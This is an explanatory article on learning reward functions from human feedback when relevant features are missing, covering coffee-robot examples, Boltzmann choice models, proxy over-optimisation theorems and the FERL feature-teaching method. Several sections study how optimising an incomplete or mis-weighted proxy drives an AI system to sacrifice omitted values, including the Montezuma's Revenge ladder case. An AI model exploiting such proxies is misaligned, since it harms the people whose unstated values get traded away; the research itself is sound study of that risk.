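# Learning reward functions from human feedback when the relevant features are not specified in advance

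## Rewards, features and human feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from what they do or choose. The program learns a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or to a whole course of action, and the machine then acts to make that number as high as possible. Most methods build this function from features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop. A designer usually lists the features before learning starts, and the program learns only how much each one counts. If people care about something that is not on the list, the program cannot represent it.

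Some tasks don't require learning a reward. In chess, an example from Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025), a win can get 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0, because a player guards the queen only in order to win. Writing a reward by hand rarely works outside games. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that is rewarded for the dust it sweeps up, and whose best strategy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. Even a designer who thought of everything that mattered would still have to decide how much weight to give each consideration. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts from this problem. A driver balances several aims at once, and it is hard to write down exactly how they trade off, but a program can observe someone who drives well.

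### A robot that carries coffee

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table. Its owner wants the mug kept upright, close to the table and away from her laptop. Variants of this example are common in the robotics literature. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the robot's state consists of the positions and velocities of the arm's joints. This is a raw state, an unprocessed description of the situation. For other machines, the raw state might be the pixels of a camera image or the text of an answer.

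None of the joint angles is "distance from the laptop". A feature is a function that computes such a quantity from the raw state. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, define the three that matter here as follows: uprightness is how closely the vertical axis of the arm's hand lines up with the true vertical, height is the hand's vertical distance above the table, and laptop distance is measured horizontally. The usual reward function then takes a linear form:

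R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states that the arm passes through from start to finish. Φ(τ) lists the sum of each feature's values over all the states in τ, and θ lists a weight for each feature. The dot means that each feature total is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The designer supplies the features, and the learner has to find θ.

The comparison below of two possible paths uses invented numbers, with each total rescaled to between 0 and 1. "Lowness" is height reversed, so that larger values are better.

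| Feature | Weight | Path A (higher, goes round the laptop) | Path B (lower, goes over the laptop) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprightness | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowness | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Laptop distance | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reward | | 2 | 1 |

Path A wins, although it is worse on lowness, because this owner gives the laptop twice the weight.

### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

The owner can convey her weights in three main ways. In a demonstration, she guides the arm through the whole task, by hand or remotely. In a correction, she intervenes while the robot works, for instance by pushing the cup down towards the table. In a comparison, she watches two behaviours and picks the better one. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) treats the three as complementary, because a demonstration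 outlines the task, a correction refines one part of it, and a comparison shows where the robot's own attempts go right or wrong.

Roboticists took some time to treat pushes as feedback. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm yields and then returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. Losey and colleagues argue that a person who pushes the arm is usually objecting to the plan, and that the robot should revise its weights for the rest of the task. Changing the weights, and not just the path, lets the correction carry over, so after a correction towards one table, the arm also moves closer to a second table.

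Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward which that behaviour pursues, more or less well, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. The alternative to IRL is imitation, which copies the behaviour without inferring a reward. According to Bobu and colleagues, imitation needs no model of how people choose, but it reproduces their mistakes and copes badly with changed conditions. They say reward learning can generalise better but requires assumptions about people and a good deal of data. Since the field began, researchers have hoped that learned rewards would transfer to new conditions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

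Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, also identified the main obstacle, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For a linear reward, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the problem as finding weights whose optimal behaviour has the same average feature totals as the expert's. But a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. The learner therefore needs another criterion for selecting a reward function, and most current work uses a probabilistic model of how people choose.

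### From choices to weights

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one such model covers all three kinds of feedback. Each is a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set contains the two behaviours on show. In a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have performed. In a correction it contains every push she could have given, and the model translates each push into a full trajectory by spreading the displacement smoothly over the rest of the path. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability that she picks a particular option:

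P(τ) = exp(β × R(τ)) / Σ exp(β × R(τ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options τ′. β measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, their probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

The two paths in the table have rewards 2 and 1. With β = 1, the probability that the owner prefers path A is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. With β = 3, it would be about 0.95. For a given β, the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both paths keep the cup upright, so uprightness cancels. However many times the owner compares these two paths, the answers would not show how much the owner minds a tilted cup.

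The learner uses the model to infer the weights from her choices. Suppose it gives equal odds to two sets of weights, the one in the table and another that differs only in having a laptop weight of 0. Under the second set, path A earns 0.8 and path B earns 1, so the model gives her a 45% chance of picking A, compared with 73% under the first. If she picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first set from 0.50 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.45), or about 0.62. Four more independent answers of the same kind would raise it to about 0.92. A run of careful demonstrations also makes the all-zero reward improbable, because under that reward every path is equally likely.

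The formula is still widely used. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and the off switch. It is also the usual basis for the reward models that developers use to train language models. These are learned reward functions, mostly neural networks trained on comparisons.

Learning a reward from feedback requires an assumption about how people give it, and that assumption is sometimes wrong. Van Roy recounts an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which people compared clips from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The program trained on the learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's interpretation is that people preferred clips that brought the player nearer to the key, but the reward model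 was fitted as if they were judging only what happened within each clip, so it assigned reward to climbing the ladder. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a subtler risk with demonstrations and corrections. The set of options the person had in mind is never observed, and a wrong guess about it can lead to the wrong reward.

### What the feature list decides

Without the laptop row in the table, the learner has only uprightness and lowness. If two new paths have the same tilt and height throughout, but one passes over the laptop and the other stays well clear of it, their feature totals are identical. Their rewards are therefore equal for any θ, and the Boltzmann model gives each path a probability of one half. Even if the owner always chooses the clear path, no setting of the weights can reproduce her preference.

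Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network does not help if the network receives the same two features, because it gets the same input for both paths and returns the same output. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards a program can learn, however powerful the function on top of them. More data narrows the search among those rewards but does not add new ones. Tracking uncertainty about θ is not enough either. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that methods of this kind compare the available hypotheses with one another without checking whether any of them is right. The feedback about the laptop then changes the wrong weights, which affects what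 the robot does.

*A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) remarks that the linear form hardly restricts the possible rewards in practice, because a designer can always add more complex features. The difficulty is that the designer has to supply these features.

Writing a complete list of features is difficult, partly because the designer works before the user arrives. In an example from the 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues, the maker of a household robot may not know how a given family wants the robot to treat their possessions, and a system without a measure of fragility cannot learn to handle fragile things with care. Tasks also change. Mehta and Losey imagine a robot arm that arrives on a factory floor with no features for the orientation of a chair or the attachment of its legs. Even when designers think of a relevant aspect, they still need a formula for it, which can take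 a good deal of trial and error.

A very long list of features also causes problems. Each extra feature gives the learner another possible explanation for the same behaviour, and some of these explanations are spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. In the extreme case, the learner's representation, the set of quantities it uses to describe a situation, is the raw state itself. The raw state leaves nothing out if the sensors pick up enough, but Bobu and colleagues expect a reward learned from it to need a massive amount of diverse data before it holds across environments.

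Researchers in this field often say it is impossible to list every relevant feature. They base this judgement on practice rather than proof, and four or five features may be enough for a fixed task in a fixed workplace. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) notes that language models can now easily extract relevant features from a description of the task. However, that description may not mention what a particular owner cares about.

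### Missing, underspecified and irrelevant features

A learner can be wrong about the laptop for more than one reason. Laptop distance is a missing feature if the owner cares about it and the features on the learner's list cannot express it. It is an underspecified feature if it is on the list but her feedback carries too little information about it. Merker and colleagues describe how this happens when someone demonstrating the task concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the arm passes the laptop at a different distance each time. An irrelevant feature is on the list but does not matter to her. The simulated coffee scene in *Asking Smarter Questions* includes four irrelevant objects: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.

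Demonstrations alone may not distinguish an underspecified feature from an irrelevant one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* shows this by replacing the single β with a separate βᵢ for each feature, which represents how much care the demonstrator gave it. The probability of a demonstration then depends on the products βᵢ × θᵢ. A product of zero may mean that the owner does not care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) or that she cares but was not attending to it (βᵢ = 0), and the demonstrations are equally probable either way. Further feedback aimed at that feature can distinguish the two cases, and both of the 2026 papers by Merker and colleagues propose ways to ask for it. Both also assume that the list already contains the feature. If it is missing, the model has no θᵢ that more feedback of the ordinary kind could help estimate.

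The boundaries are less clear in practice. A list of features may include an aspect that the owner cares about but measure it badly. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) distinguishes this from leaving the aspect out. It also warns that when a robot's features fail to explain what a person did, it can be hard to tell whether the features are inadequate or the person was imprecise.

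### Three responses

Researchers have responded to incomplete feature lists in three ways. The first is to find the missing features, for example by having a person move the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance, and then learn weights over the longer list. The second is to drop the list and train a neural network to compute the reward from the raw state, which is called deep IRL when the network learns from demonstrations. The third is to rely less on an inferred reward and have the machine copy people's demonstrations and follow their orders.

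Methods differ in whether the learner can tell that a feature is missing, how much human input it needs, whether what it learned holds in new situations, and whether people can inspect and correct the result.

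## What goes wrong when a reward leaves something out

A missing feature can cause harm at two stages. During learning, its influence can distort the weights of the listed features, so the machine misjudges things it could have judged correctly. This error is called mislearning. When the machine later acts on its reward, it may sacrifice an aspect the reward omits to get more of what the reward includes, because protecting the omitted aspect adds nothing to the reward. This problem, called over-optimisation, can occur even if all the weights are right.

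### A weight with the wrong sign

Suppose the owner of the coffee robot likes direct routes and dislikes routes that pass close to her laptop. Let x₁ be directness and x₂ closeness to the laptop, and standardise both, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her reward for a route is

R = 1 × x₁ − 2 × x₂

The laptop stands in the middle of the table. Direct routes therefore tend to pass close to it, and the correlation between the two features is 0.8. The robot has directness on its list but nothing about the laptop. It collects her ratings of many routes and fits one weight by least squares, which means choosing the weight with the smallest average squared error. That weight is

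w = 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

The robot learns to avoid direct routes, although the user likes them. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The estimated weight on directness is its true weight of 1 plus the missing feature's weight of −2 multiplied by the correlation between the two features. With these weights, the estimate is negative whenever the correlation is above 0.5. Here the correlation is 0.8, so more ratings only bring the estimate closer to −0.6.

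While the laptop stays where it is, the error is hard to notice. The robot's predictions correlate with the owner's ratings at about 0.45. If both features follow a bell curve, the robot picks the better of two random routes about 65% of the time. The true weight of 1 would predict her ratings worse, because −0.6 is the best weight for a learner that has only this feature.

Then she moves the laptop to a spot where direct routes come no closer to it than other routes. Her preferences are the same, but the correlation between the features is now 0, and the robot's predictions correlate at −0.45 with her ratings. It picks the better route about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The arithmetic differs if the robot learns from comparisons through the Boltzmann model, but leaving out the laptop can distort the weight on directness in the same way.

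### Good demonstrations can mislead

A learner can go wrong even when the person demonstrates the task perfectly. An IRL method that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals, such as Abbeel and Ng's, achieves the same average reward as the demonstrator if the true reward is linear in those features. This no longer holds when the reward depends on features the learner lacks.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with a row of five cells that have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. It does best by heading right and then alternating between the two best cells. But the learner can only detect whether the agent is in the middle cell. An agent that heads left and alternates between the two worst cells visits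 the middle equally often, so the learner may end up with either behavior.

A less ambitious demonstration would be safer. If the teacher goes to the middle and then alternates between the cells worth 0 and 0.5, the worst the learner can do is alternate between the cells worth 0 and −0.5.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk. They scale the true weights w so that the weight vector has length 1, and consider every change v in the true feature totals that leaves the learner's own features unchanged. The teaching risk ρ is the most that such an invisible change, of length at most 1, can add to the true reward:

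ρ = max (w · v), over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Here A is the matrix that converts the true features into the ones the learner observes. If the learner lacks some of the true features, ρ is the length of the part of w that covers them. The coffee example had weights of 0.5 for uprightness, 1 for lowness and 2 for laptop distance, which form a vector of length 2.29. Without laptop distance, the robot's teaching risk is 2 / 2.29, or about 0.87. Without uprightness, the risk would be 0.22. In the row of cells, the risk is 1, the maximum, because the one cell the learner can recognise has a weight of 0.

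The teaching risk, ρ, limits how much reward the learner can lose. Haug and colleagues prove that if the learner observes some of the true features and matches the demonstrator's totals for them to within ε, the difference in true reward is less than ε + ρ × D, where D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. Good demonstrations therefore lead to good behaviour when ρ is small. In simulations on a 20 × 20 grid with 100 true features, performance varied less as the risk fell, but many learners with a fairly high risk also performed well, and Haug and colleagues call the bound overly conservative. High risk mattered least when later rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because the learner then only had to find one good region, however far away.

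Computing ρ requires the true weights, so a learner that doesn't know what it is missing cannot calculate it. Haug and colleagues have a teacher who knows the weights use ρ to decide which feature to teach next.

### Optimising an incomplete reward

Over-optimisation can occur even without an error in learning the reward function. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a person who gives a robot a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what she wants. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute she cares about. Her utility U is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound.

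The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot changes the world gradually through feasible states, pushing the proxy towards its highest feasible value. The robot's path is otherwise unrestricted.

In one example, the designer of a system that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy the system optimizes, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

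Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each. If it raises revenue and engagement equally and wastes nothing, it passes through these states:

| State | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
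| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back at its starting level | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy raises utility at first. Each attribute uses resources in proportion to the square of its value, so each added unit takes more resources than the one before. At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough resources for about twice as much revenue. The exchange is even when all four attributes equal 5. Beyond that point, each gain in revenue requires a larger loss of diversity, so utility falls. The proxy keeps rising and doesn't show that this has happened. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

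They prove (Theorem 1) that if the state of the world converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose that diversity were still above its bound in the final state. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the earlier state could not have been the end point.

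Leaving attributes out of a reward is not always disastrous, since a person may care very little about them. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it is, which is that for every number u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worse than u. Diminishing returns can make this condition hold. When it holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is, as long as the lower bound of some omitted attribute is low enough. When it fails, a robot can optimise at least one incomplete proxy without this loss.

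The proof uses the same exchange of resources. Because the set is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an omitted attribute and raise one that the proxy includes. The proxy then exceeds its highest value in the set, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy has to leave the set, and utility falls below u.

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Theorem 2 doesn't fully explain why proxies fail, partly because the lower bounds may not be low. In his example, utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy gives a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3) but a small gain for someone who starts at (2, 2). The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a minimum, although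 a proxy can clearly do damage under those functions too.

Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start. The recommendation example satisfies the condition, because the highest feasible utility without any diversity is about 17.3, compared with 18.8 at the start. These results all concern the long run, and Neth points out that they don't show how soon the harm comes.

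### Holding things constant or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to let the robot's instructions refer to the full state, so that the robot keeps every attribute outside the proxy at its current level. A suitable proxy then rises only when utility does. But the robot must avoid disturbing many attributes that nobody has listed, and it may have little room to improve anything. In the recommendation example, if diversity and well-being stay at 6.4, revenue and engagement can rise only from 3 to about 3.007.

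The other remedy is for the person to update the proxy regularly. She calculates each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, and puts the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, near the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases utility if the robot doesn't waste resources. Without this condition, the robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The robot also has to move slowly enough for her to update the proxy in time, and it has to obey when she changes the proxy or tells it to stop.

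Revenue and engagement are the two most sensitive attributes at the start of the recommendation example, so the designer's proxy is the right one for a while. If the system keeps the two equal, all four sensitivities are the same once every attribute reaches 5, and the designer should stop there. The remedies can also be combined. If U is concave and C is convex, the process converges to the best feasible state when the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attribute and the robot keeps the rest constant.

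Neth objects that the person would need to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and if she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the less demanding rule of stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse. But someone has to notice the decline, which is hard if the effects are delayed or have several causes. An owner can easily see a mug pass over her laptop, but a decline in a community's well-being may take years to show.

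### Proxies that leave nothing out

The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply to proxies that ignore at least one attribute. Neth observes that real proxies need not do this. For example, someone who cares about two things but doesn't know how much weight each deserves might simply add them up. Other people use a proxy because it correlates with what they want. Neth shows that Theorem 1 still applies if such a proxy omits the thing they want, and that it helps explain why the correlation disappears when the proxy is optimised. Theorem 1 does not apply to a proxy that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly.

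*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute the person cares about and differ from her utility only in how they trade attributes off against one another. On the Pareto frontier, no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper shows that if the feasible states are bounded, then for any state on this frontier there is a proxy of this kind that leads to a utility no higher than that state's when a robot optimises it without limit. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs a restaurant's kitchen and cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. There is a proxy that rises with both but is highest when the agent gives up satisfaction completely.

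In the recommendation example, weighting attributes wrongly can lower utility more than omitting some of them. Suppose a proxy includes all four attributes but weights revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others. Its optimum has revenue at about 9.85 and the rest at about 0.99 each, for a utility of 12.8. The proxy that ignored diversity and well-being led to a higher utility, 14.1.

A proxy that includes every attribute still offers some protection, because the robot ends up somewhere on the frontier. In this example, the lowest utility on the frontier is 10, when everything goes to revenue, while the worst feasible state has a utility of 0. Such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible region has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but not very natural.

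Cross and colleagues also prove a theorem that doesn't depend on attributes. Suppose the world has a finite number of states, |X|, people rate each one between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the machine's ratings differ from theirs in at most a fraction β of the states. The machine's ratings are a proxy for the human ones, and the paper calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit always leads to the lowest human rating. If people don't rate all states equally and give none a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1/|X|.

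The proof uses a proxy that copies the human ratings except at the worst state, which it rates 1. Any optimiser of this proxy ends up in that state. If β is below 1/|X|, even one disagreement is too many, so the only proxy that passes is the human ratings themselves.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which makes two trains collide, 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but rates the collision 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the settings. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so β would have to be below about one in a million to exclude such a proxy. The requirement is looser if people rate some states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then get all of those wrong as well. In a continuous world, catastrophic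 proxies exist however strict the test is, because a narrow enough spike in the proxy at the worst state hardly affects the rate of disagreement.

### What the existence of a bad proxy implies

Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, if the theorem's conditions hold. Cross and colleagues prove only that at least one of the proxies that pass a given test is catastrophic. A high rate of agreement with human ratings therefore cannot show on its own that a reward is safe to optimise without limit. But Cross and colleagues note that their result doesn't show that training is likely to produce a catastrophic proxy, and they expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict.

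A reward built from a short list of features is unlikely to spike at a single state. For example, a weighted sum of uprightness and lowness cannot give one state a very high reward without also raising the reward of similar states. A neural network that computes the reward from the raw state can produce such a spike more easily. The result about trade-offs is harder to dismiss because wrong weights are an ordinary mistake, and leaving out a feature that correlates with a listed one can cause them.

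Estimating how likely a catastrophic proxy is requires knowing how often training produces each possible proxy. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that training tends to produce simple functions, but they could not derive a probability from it because the answer depends on how simplicity is measured. They recommend machines that optimise less hard, such as quantilisers, which choose from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Experiments also provide evidence of over-optimisation in learned reward models, where Neth notes a rise and fall similar to the one in the recommendation example.

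## The first view: people teach the missing features

A demonstration carries information about both which aspects of a task matter and how much each one counts. If a robot has no laptop feature and its owner guides its arm around her laptop, the robot has to work out both from the same movement. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the person first teach the missing feature separately, and that the robot then learn how much weight to give it.

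Bobu and colleagues give three reasons in their 2022 paper for teaching features separately. First, a single path has many explanations, since someone who steers around a laptop may also have kept the cup upright, or may just like curved paths. Second, good demonstrations stay on good paths and so reveal little about the states a person dislikes, whereas someone who teaches the laptop feature deliberately starts above the laptop. Third, a demonstration gives evidence only about the total reward of a path, while a movement that teaches one feature can rank all the states along it.

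### Earlier attempts to build features from demonstrations

Some earlier methods construct features without any extra human input. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) start from a large collection of component features and use a logical "and" to join those relevant to the demonstrated behaviour. For the coffee robot, joining the components "the hand is within 30 cm of the laptop" and "the mug is full" could produce the feature "a full mug is within 30 cm of the laptop".

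Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea a probabilistic form. Their algorithm builds features from yes-or-no statements, which it can also negate, without fixing the number of features in advance. It repeatedly makes random changes to the features and weights, and tends to keep changes that help explain the demonstrations better.

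One of their tests uses a grid with coloured objects. The true reward is 1 in cells less than 3 steps from the first colour and less than 2 from the second, −2 in cells that meet only the first condition, and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm constructed four features, and the two with the largest weights matched these conditions exactly. Levine and colleagues' method produced 21 features on the same problem.

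Both methods can only combine the components they are given. Choi and Kim assume that an expert supplies every component that might influence the reward. For a 32 × 32 grid with four colours, this meant 128 components, one for each pairing of colour and distance. If none of the coffee robot's components involves the laptop, no combination of them will either.

### From a feature trace to a reward

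Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL) uses a neural network to compute the new feature from the raw state, so it does not need hand-made components. People provide feature traces to train this network. Bobu and colleagues reject the option of showing people many states and asking for the feature's value in each, because the network would need a very large number of answers and people are unreliable at giving exact values.

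Suppose the arm is carrying the mug over the laptop and the owner pushes it aside. When the robot detects that its existing features cannot explain the push, it pauses and requests traces. She records each one by placing the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moving it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She does this in several directions and from several heights, because repeating the same trace would not help. The traces do not show whether being close to the laptop is good or bad.

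Let φ(s) be the number that the network computes for state s. FERL assumes that φ falls along each trace, so every state should have a higher value than the states after it. For each such pair, the network's two values give a probability that the earlier state s ranks above the later state s′:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with feature values in place of rewards. Training minimises the ordering loss, the sum of −log P(s ≻ s′) over all ordered pairs. If two states have the same value, P is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the earlier state's value is higher by 2, P is about 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13. Because the formula is probabilistic, training can still learn the feature if the person's hand wobbles along the way.

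The ordering loss compares states only within a trace. The network could therefore give a value of 5 to the start of one trace and 2 to the start of another, even though both start directly above the laptop. To prevent this, FERL adds a second loss over every pair of starting states and every pair of final states. Each pair contributes −log P(s ≻ s′) − log P(s′ ≻ s), which has a minimum of 1.39 when the two values are equal and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2.

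A trace of 31 states, the average length that Bobu and colleagues report in 2022, contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. (The 2021 paper reports an average of 39 states, or 741 ordered pairs per trace.) Ten 31-state traces provide 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equivalence pairs, 45 between starts and 45 between ends. With so few equivalence pairs, the trained network can give the starts of different traces quite different values. The researchers therefore included each equivalence pair five times and multiplied its loss by ten, so that the 90 pairs count about as much as 4,500 would.

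The number of ordered pairs makes the human input look larger than it is. The 30 comparisons between neighbouring states determine the order of all 31 states, and the other 435 follow from them. Even so, the person provides this order in one movement instead of answering 30 questions.

The ordering loss can keep falling as the gaps between values grow, so the scale of the network's output is arbitrary. FERL normalises the output using the highest and lowest values the network produces on the training data. Without this step, a weight of 2 on the laptop feature could mean a strong preference or hardly any, depending on the scale.

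The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero. Its plan stays the same at first, because it now knows what closeness to the laptop is but not how the owner feels about it. The original push supplies that information. The robot spreads the push over the rest of the path to get a corrected trajectory τ′, and compares the feature totals of τ′ with those of the planned trajectory τ:

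new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(τ′) − Φ(τ))

Here α sets the size of the step. Bobu and colleagues use a minus sign instead, which is correct when the weights measure cost. Suppose the weight on closeness to the laptop starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the total for closeness is 6 on the planned path and 2 on the corrected one. The update changes the weight to −0.4, so the robot plans a new path that stays further from the laptop.

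FERL changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, which is the new feature if the person has just taught one. Bobu and colleagues base this rule on earlier research in which people found it easier to correct one feature at a time. The rule also means that the weight on height doesn't change just because the hand rose a little during the push.

The owner can also start with an empty list of features. Bobu and colleagues added this version in 2022. She teaches the robot the features one by one and then gives a few demonstrations, from which it learns all the weights.

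### How well the network learned six features

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints. A teacher who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces for each of four features and 40 for each of two more complex features, "moved laptop" and "between objects".

| Feature | What it measures | How the teacher traced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | From high up down to the table |
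| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | From above the laptop outwards |
| Moved laptop | The same, with the laptop in a place not used in training | As above, with the laptop in various places |
| Proxemics | Closeness to a person, extending further in front than at the sides | From directly in front of the person out to an imagined ellipse |
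| Between objects | Being above either of two objects or, less strongly, between them | Outwards from each object, along the line between them and away from that line |

They compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. For most features, more traces lowered the error and made the result depend less on which traces the network received.

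The network learned the between-objects feature less well, capturing roughly where the two objects were but missing the finer structure. This feature also required a more elaborate trace. A path along the line between the objects does not start at the feature's highest value or end at its lowest, so the teacher had to give the feature's strength at each end as a percentage.

Part of the difficulty came from the raw state. A full description of the scene had 97 numbers: 7 joint angles, 21 coordinates for the joints, 6 for the objects and 63 entries describing how the joints were rotated. The joint angles determine the joints' positions and rotations, but the network learned better when it received these directly. The drawback is that many of the numbers vary together. For example, if the hand happens to tilt as it moves away from the laptop, its tilt predicts the order of the states just as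 well as its distance does, and a network trained on only ten traces may learn tilt instead of distance.

Bobu and colleagues reduced the description to 36 numbers, 27 for positions and 9 for the orientation of the hand. Spurious correlations still interfered with learning the proxemics and moved-laptop features, so in the main experiments they gave the network only the positions or only the orientation. When they gave it only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, the network also learned the fine structure of the between-objects feature.

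FERL therefore still leaves some of the work to the designer, who must know that the feature concerns the hand and two particular objects to choose those nine coordinates. The researchers tried to automate the choice between positions and orientation by briefly training one network on each, using half of the traces, and keeping the one that did better on the other half. This picked the right inputs in about 85% of experiments, and the learned feature was worse when it picked the wrong ones. They also suggest having the robot ask the person which inputs matter. They had not yet extended the method to camera images, which have far more inputs.

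### Teachers who don't know the algorithm

Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 participants, all with a technical background, to find out whether other people could teach features. The pandemic ruled out sessions with the real arm, so the participants dragged a simulated one with a mouse. After a ten-minute introduction with a practice feature, each gave ten traces for the table, laptop and proxemics features.

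The resulting features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of an untrained network. The difference between participants and experts was not significant (p = 0.096), but 12 people are too few to establish that the two groups teach equally well, and Bobu and colleagues still expect novices to do somewhat worse. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found the mouse frustrating. The participants' features were good enough to be useful when the robot lacked only one feature, but the errors mattered more when the robot had to build a whole reward from three taught features.

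The researchers told the participants which features to teach, whereas an owner at home has to realise what the robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues argue that we can assume someone who has just pushed the robot's arm knows what she was correcting. That is reasonable when the robot is moving a mug above a laptop, but people can dislike a movement without being able to say why. The study did not test whether people can teach a feature that nobody has described to them.

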